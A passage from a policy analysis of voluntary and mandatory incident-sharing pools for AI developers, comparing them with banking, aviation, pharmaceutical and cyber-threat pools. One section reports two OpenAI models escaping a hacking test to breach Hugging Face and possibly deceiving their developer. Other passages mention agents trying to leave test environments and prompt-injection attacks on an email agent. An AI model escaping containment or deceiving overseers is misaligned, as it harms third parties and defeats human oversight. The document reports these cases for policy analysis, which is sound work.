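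The bill has run into opposition mainly because its exemption also covers agreements to delay the development or release of AI models, provided that the companies notify the Justice Department first. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on an attempt to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and also want permission to agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse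 and proposes ways to hold safety talks without an exemption.

The question put to the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was also about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. An agreement to exchange attack logs restricts competition much less than an agreement to delay a product, so a separate bill on information sharing might attract less opposition.

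### Lawsuits over the incidents themselves

An antitrust exemption would not protect a developer from a lawsuit by a customer whose files its AI agent leaked. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other (discovery) and subpoena outsiders, such as the organiser of a pool. A confidentiality agreement between the pool's members does not override a court order.

The mailbox developer's own files are open to discovery whether or not it joins, so only the extra exposure counts against joining, though that could still be considerable. A clear summary written for other companies' engineers may be more useful to a plaintiff than 300 raw transcripts. The organiser may keep its copy after the developer has deleted the original. If the developer's lawyers analysed the incident, sharing their analysis with rivals could forfeit the legal privilege that protects it.

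Reading the pooled data also carries a legal risk. A rival that receives the mailbox logs and doesn't fix its own agent can no longer claim it didn't know about the attack if the same one hits its customers. That gives members a good reason to fix the problems they read about, but a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to read the data.

Lawmakers could reduce these risks with a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet set conditions. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, recommends one for developers that take part in a reporting system. It also suggests a refundable bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in instalments for taking part in good faith.

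In the earlier example of repeated cooperation, a member gained 3 per period from the pool and lost 2 by contributing. If it would also forfeit a bond worth 1 when the others caught it cheating, the smallest discount factor that keeps it honest would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. The bond would not deter undetected withholding, and a small developer might struggle to pay it.

### When the law requires a report anyway

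Governments can also change the outside option, because a developer that stays out of the pool may have to disclose an incident regardless. Suppose that exposure of an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost contracts and legal trouble. The privacy cost of sharing is $10 million multiplied by the increase in the chance of exposure:

| | Chance of exposure if it stays out | Chance if it shares | Privacy cost |
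|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, no reporting law | 10% | 40% | $3 million |
| Serious incident, law requires a report | 80% | 85% | $0.5 million |
| Near miss, sharing stays separate from reporting | 5% | 10% | $0.5 million |
| Near miss, sharing triggers a report | 5% | 60% | $5.5 million |

The probabilities are invented, but they show why reporting laws can help or hurt a pool. A developer that must report a serious incident anyway has little left to hide from the other members, but if sharing a near miss creates a duty to report it, the developer does better not to share it. The Frontier Model Forum warns against this deterrent effect, arguing that companies "will rationally limit what they share". The Forum states in presentation slides that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

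Current laws do less in either direction than the table suggests. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four types of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

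The Hugging Face breach shows how much these definitions leave out. The two OpenAI models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw while the company was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with its usual filters against such work switched off. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth type of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, though the models may only have used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to involve an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI reports that Californian officials concluded the incident fell below the state's threshold.

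The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, even for a reportable incident. The authorities would learn that something had happened, but the report would not contain the prompts, reasoning traces or test conditions that another developer could learn from. So a developer that has filed a report still has most of its secrets to lose by sharing the full log.

The EU's AI Act also requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of them. A regulator can therefore receive a report without anyone finding out why the models behaved as they did.

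### Who should hear about near misses

A pool most needs reports of near misses, and the Frontier Model Forum wants such reporting to stay voluntary. It argues that a duty to report every anomaly or false alarm would overwhelm regulators and make companies less willing to share early warnings. Vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, and short deadlines would produce unreliable reports if companies had to explain an incident before they knew its cause.

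The concern about definitions is reasonable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. A broad reading of this definition might include all 40 of the mailbox developer's successful attacks, even though they happened in a test meant to find them.

GovAI takes the opposite view in its September 2026 brief. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, requiring independent investigations of the serious ones, and making developers preserve specified data. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent AI break-ins from researchers, government testers, the breached companies and the developers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI's voluntary investigation produced useful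 lessons, but its limited scope left important questions unanswered.

The order of events supports GovAI. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. OpenAI might have come forward anyway, but when an agent tries and fails to leave its test environment, there is no victim to announce it. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A voluntary pool would offer some protection from this scrutiny by keeping reports confidential, but it could not make less cooperative rivals contribute.

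The two positions are easier to reconcile for the least and most serious events than for those in between. A report of a single successful attack in a routine test could stay in a voluntary pool, while companies should probably tell a regulator if an agent reached an outside company's systems, even if it did no damage. For the events in the middle, Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem, and it could combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymous reports. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because without them a duty to report whatever an assessment finds gives companies a reason not to look for problems.

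GovAI also proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. In the last row of the table, suppose a safe harbour cut the cost of exposure from $10 million to $2 million for a developer that came forward. Its expected cost if it shared would be $1.2 million. If it stayed silent, it would still face a 5% chance of losing the full $10 million, an expected cost of $0.5 million. The privacy cost of sharing would therefore fall from $5.5 million to $0.7 million. The real reduction might be smaller, because a safe harbour can protect a company from fines and some lawsuits, but customers may still leave.

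GovAI's final recommendation is for regulators to ensure that lessons from incidents reach the whole industry. This would change the joining inequality more than any of the other tools. If rivals will learn how to repair their email agents whether or not the mailbox developer shares the attack, the developer gives up almost no competitive advantage by contributing it to a pool. But the developer would also receive its rivals' lessons without joining, so it would gain less from a voluntary pool.

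## Pools that competitors in other industries have kept going

Banks, airlines and drug companies have also had to decide whether to share records they would rather keep private, and some of their pools have lasted for decades. The oldest, in aviation and banking, predate differential privacy and depend on anonymity, neutral operators and rewards from regulators.

### Banks' losses from fraud and mistakes

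In 2002 a group of large banks founded ORX, a not-for-profit association, to exchange records of operational losses, which come from fraud, system failures, mistakes and lawsuits rather than bad loans or falling markets. *ORX seeks to double membership* reports that ORX started with 12 banks and that its chairman, Joe Sabatini of JP Morgan, thought it needed 20 to 30. After five years it had 36 members and a database of 63,554 losses, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. The latest figures, in ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), cover 79 banks and 1,292,110 losses worth €674 billion.

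ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) required members to report every loss of at least €20,000, across all their banking activities and countries, with some exceptions for legal concerns. Members resubmitted their full history every quarter, with any corrections. A new member could leave out parts of its business whose data were not yet good enough, but ORX expected it to have a plan for adding them.

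Several rules protected anonymity. Members told ORX the country in which each loss occurred, but the data they got back showed only the region. ORX accepted old records from new members only in special rounds that included at least four banks. If one bank had added its history alone, the others could have compared the database before and after and picked out all its losses. For a similar reason, a bank that left the association could not remove its data from the database. A pool of six AI developers would struggle to copy the four-bank rule, because it might admit only one new member every few years.

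ORX also checked the data before releasing them. The accounting firm PwC asked banks about suspicious entries and passed their answers to ORX, and each bank was expected to have an independent party review its data every year. Such checks would be harder for AI developers, because a successful red-team attack may leave no record outside the red team's own files, whereas a loss of €20,000 shows up in a bank's accounts.

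Banks accepted these demands partly because of Basel II, a new set of international capital rules. *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture* reports that banks using an advanced method of measuring operational risk could need 25% less capital for it than banks using the standard method. To qualify, they needed better data than most had. If the standard method required a bank to hold €1 billion, a 25% reduction would free €250 million, saving the bank €25 million a year if its capital cost 10%. In the joining inequality, that saving works like a payment from the regulator. ORX also adopted a give-to-get rule, under which a bank could see data only for the types of business in which it had submitted its own.

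In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, decided to replace the advanced method with a standard formula. Dozens of banks still contribute to the pool, so the data itself now seems useful enough to them to justify taking part. They use it to compare their losses with their peers' and to estimate how often rare, expensive failures happen.

Reporting a loss does a bank little competitive harm. If an unnamed European bank reports that it lost €2 million by miscalculating fees, rivals can check their own calculations, but few customers will switch banks as a result.

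ORX's published rules do not mention differential privacy. ORX could use it to protect any single loss in the grand total without distorting the total much. If no loss exceeded €5 billion, noise with a typical size of €10 billion would give an ε of 0.5 and change the €674 billion total by about 1.5%. But ORX also gives members individual losses through its *Global Banking Loss Data Service*, and that much noise would make each of those figures useless.

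Nobody appears to have measured how many losses the exchange has prevented. Members' total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. Without a comparison to similar banks outside the pool, neither change shows whether the exchange works.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. The pilots told their company, which had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) recounts this as the background to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which it started with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1976.

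Contributors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are mostly individuals, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports up to the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. NASA runs the system. The FAA, which can punish pilots, pays for it and promises not to use the reports for enforcement. NASA's analysts may phone a reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details, send back the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of submission, and destroy the original.

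Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's licence for a violation it learns about in another way, provided that the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it. This applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

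Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and doesn't know whether the FAA noticed. The pilot sees a 10% chance of a suspension that would cost $20,000 in lost pay. Reporting the mistake insures the pilot against that loss, so the report is worth $2,000 to the pilot and may take only half an hour to write.

Only people who file a report get this protection, but anyone can search the ASRS database. Unlike a give-to-get rule, the protection therefore lets NASA publish the lessons without weakening the incentive to contribute.

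The reports have led to changes. By the end of 2023 NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The programme's director, Linda Connell, told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the reports had also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. She said NASA had not breached a reporter's confidentiality in the first million reports.

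The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many aircraft. NASA's briefing also does not estimate how many accidents the system has prevented.

Airlines contribute as companies to a newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA launched in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs it as a neutral operator. ASIAS combines data recorded on aircraft with safety reports from airline staff, and an airline can compare its own record with an industry average without seeing any rival's data. According to NASA, by 2016 ASRS reports were one of 185 sources that the FAA and the industry used to monitor risk.

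The system works for pilots because they give up little privacy and get valuable protection from punishment. Airlines bear any competitive loss from the reports, but they do not decide whether a pilot files one. They also benefit from each other's reports, since their aircraft use the same runways and fly past the same mountains.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects pilots by removing names and adds no mathematical noise. It receives more than 100,000 reports a year, so it could add noise to published counts and keep them accurate. Noise would not suit its safety alerts, which have to name the right runway.

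### Encrypted pools of ten drug companies and seven large firms

MELLODDY, a pool of ten drug companies, is closer in size to a pool of AI developers. Over three years, the companies trained shared machine-learning models to predict how molecules would behave, including whether they might be toxic. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), they used more than 2.6 billion measurements on more than 21 million molecules. The companies treated these data as trade secrets and never showed them to each other.

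*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked. Each company's model had a shared part, which learned general patterns from everyone's data, and a private part, which made predictions for the company's own laboratory tests. In each round of training, the companies sent encrypted updates to a server, which added them up without being able to read them. Each company then used the total to improve the shared part.

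All ten companies ended up with better models, but the gains were modest. Oldenhof and colleagues found that the shared models typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% when estimating how active they were. The companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the sorting task, where 1 is perfect, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. A model that started at 0.70 would therefore have reached about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions also grew by about a tenth.

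The team rejected differential privacy because of what Oldenhof and colleagues call "unacceptable accuracy degradation". Their own tests showed that they needed some protection, because someone who saw a single company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in that company's data. Adding the updates together did not fully prevent this, but it hid which company the molecule came from. That protection would fail if one company joined or left during training, because the others could compare the totals before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups, much like ORX's four-bank rule.

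The companies lost little competitive advantage, even though the shared models improved a tool they use to compete. A rival learned to predict the behaviour of molecules slightly better, but it did not learn which molecules another company was developing. The gains were also markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug, which are problems all ten companies face.

AI developers would lose more competitive advantage than drug companies do if they trained a shared filter this way. The filter would directly protect a rival's email agent, whereas a drug company still has to discover, test and win approval for a drug before it profits from a better prediction.

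Encryption also made contributions harder to check. Each company chose which tests to include, and the others could not see what it had left out. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that sabotage was unlikely because false data could damage the saboteur's own model more than anyone else's, but this does not address companies that keep their best data to themselves. They acknowledge that secure aggregation makes it difficult to measure each member's contribution, which would matter if members wanted to be paid in proportion to it.

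MELLODDY received €18 million from the European Union and participating drug companies, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). That funding covered much of the handling costs in the joining inequality, so MELLODDY does not show that such a pool can pay for itself.

Drug companies have continued to cooperate in other ways. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot called FAITE, in which five companies are testing a similar method on antibodies and other biological drugs. Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models in return for permission to train them on those companies' data. Lilly can therefore set the terms itself instead of having to get a group of equals to agree.

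A smaller pool collected encrypted data on losses from cyberattacks. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the platform, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which calculates firms' combined losses without showing anyone the individual figures. Its first run covered 50 incidents at seven large firms with average revenues of $24 billion, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Every firm had to use its own cryptographic key before anyone could read the result.

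The firms learned which security failures had cost them the most. Some of the largest losses came from attacks through unauthorised network ports, although all seven firms said they blocked such ports. A firm looking only at its own records might have dismissed its loss as an exception.

Fifty incidents were still too few to estimate the financial loss from the failure of each defence, because the researchers' list had nearly 200 defences. They hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies to make this possible. Encryption reduced the privacy risk enough for seven firms to take part once, and they lost little competitive advantage because security is not their main product. The first run does not show whether they would keep contributing for years.

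*Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024) showed that, despite the encryption, the published totals exposed sensitive information about individual firms. It also found that existing privacy methods, including differential privacy, did not work well for so few participants. Magrefty proposed two alternatives. The first groups similar values and reports a summary of each group. The second breaks a figure into yes-or-no questions, which firms sometimes answer falsely at random.

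Magrefty considers these methods workable for small groups, but strong privacy would still greatly reduce accuracy. If each of seven firms answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4, ε is about 1.1. The estimated number of firms whose true answer is "yes" then has a standard deviation of 2.3, so readers could not reliably tell three firms from five.

### Cyber-threat exchanges with few contributors

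Many industries have a centre where firms exchange information about cyberattackers, such as the internet addresses they use. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled such centres in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, a firm can reach the same level of security for less money if others share what they know. But unless something rewards sharing, each firm does better by using the others' information and withholding its own. Gal-Or and Ghose's model likewise predicts only partial sharing.

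The best figures on what happens in practice come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that the American government opened in 2016. Companies, public bodies and the industry centres can all join. A participant can receive data without contributing any. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's watchdog, gives these totals:

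| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Threat indicators shared (millions) | 12.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

A few contributors account for most of the changes in the second row. A federal body that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped taking part in 2022. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants.

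These figures fit the prediction of Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn that most members will free-ride. But free-riding alone does not explain why two-thirds of the participants left a free service, since a free-rider would normally stay. When few members share, the data get worse, and many participants probably decided that the data were not worth the trouble of connecting to the system. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) had already found that the information lacked the context participants needed to act on it, partly because so few of them contributed.

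The auditors also blame the agency that runs the exchange for doing too little to recruit members. The 2025 auditors asked 135 participants for feedback. The ten who responded called the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

The safety gain is the weak term in the joining inequality, and neither privacy nor competition seems to be the main obstacle. An indicator describes an attacker rather than the company that reports it, and the exchange needs the company's consent before revealing its identity to other federal bodies. Government analysts also remove unrelated personal information. Differential privacy would not help, because a randomly altered internet address would lead firms to block the wrong computer.

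Legal protection may matter less to existing members than the lobbying over it suggests. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed in autumn 2025 until the first of its short extensions. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. That would be a bigger problem for an AI pool, which has yet to recruit most of its members.

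### How AI developers compare

Five features help to explain the different results:

| Pool | Contributors | Does one member's accident hurt the others? | Do the data improve members' products? | Regulator's role | Can anyone check contributions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORX | 79 banks | Sometimes | Slightly | Capital rules rewarded good data | Mostly, through accounts and reviews |
| ASRS | Thousands of aviation workers | Yes, if it frightens passengers | Yes, but airlines seldom compete on safety | Pays for the system and waives some penalties | Partly, by phoning reporters |
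| MELLODDY | 10 drug companies | Rarely | Yes, indirectly | None, but public money helped | Hardly, because of encryption |
| SCRAM | 7 large firms | Sometimes, through shared suppliers | Rarely | None | Hardly, because of encryption |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | 105 organisations | Sometimes, through shared systems | Mainly for security companies | Runs the exchange | Partly, by testing indicators |
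| AI developers | 6 in the Frontier Model Forum | Probably, for the worst accidents | Yes, directly | No reward for contributing | Attacks can be tested, but omissions are hard to find |

AI developers are badly placed on nearly all of these. There are as few of them as there were firms in SCRAM, but their data would improve competing products more directly than MELLODDY's did. No regulator offers them anything like a lower capital requirement or a waived penalty in return for joining. Their biggest advantage is the safety spillover, which is probably strong only for catastrophic accidents.

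ORX is the most encouraging precedent, because direct competitors have used it to report embarrassing failures to each other for more than 20 years. But its anonymity depends on having many members. A reader who knows only that one of 79 banks suffered a loss has a 1 in 79 chance of guessing which, compared with 1 in 6 for the six developers in the Forum. ORX began with 12 banks, twice the Forum's membership, and its chairman thought that was too few.

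The Frontier Model Forum says AI developers could learn from aviation. The most useful lesson may be to collect reports from individuals. The six companies together employ thousands of engineers, so a neutral body could receive many more reports from engineers than the companies would choose to send. But the FAA can reward pilots for reporting by waiving penalties, because it licenses them. No regulator licenses AI engineers, so none can offer them a similar reward. An engineer who reported a near miss would probably have more to fear from an employer, which could claim that the report disclosed trade secrets.

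A bank's loss from 2005 can still help others estimate how often a certain kind of fraud occurs, so a bank that leaves ORX gives up access to a large and useful archive. A jailbreak may be of very little use once the developer has withdrawn the model it worked on. Developers would have to keep sharing recent material, which is also the most sensitive, and a developer would lose less by leaving the pool than a bank would by leaving ORX.

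The precedents are also skewed towards success, because pools that failed early leave fewer records. ORX replaced earlier ventures among banks in Europe and North America. Of these five pools, only MELLODDY has published a direct measurement of what its members gained. The long lives of ORX and ASRS show that contributors find them worthwhile, but are weaker evidence that the pools prevent accidents.

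The theft of a collection of working jailbreaks would also do more damage than a leak from most of these pools. The theft of ORX's database would embarrass some banks, and the ASRS reports are already public.
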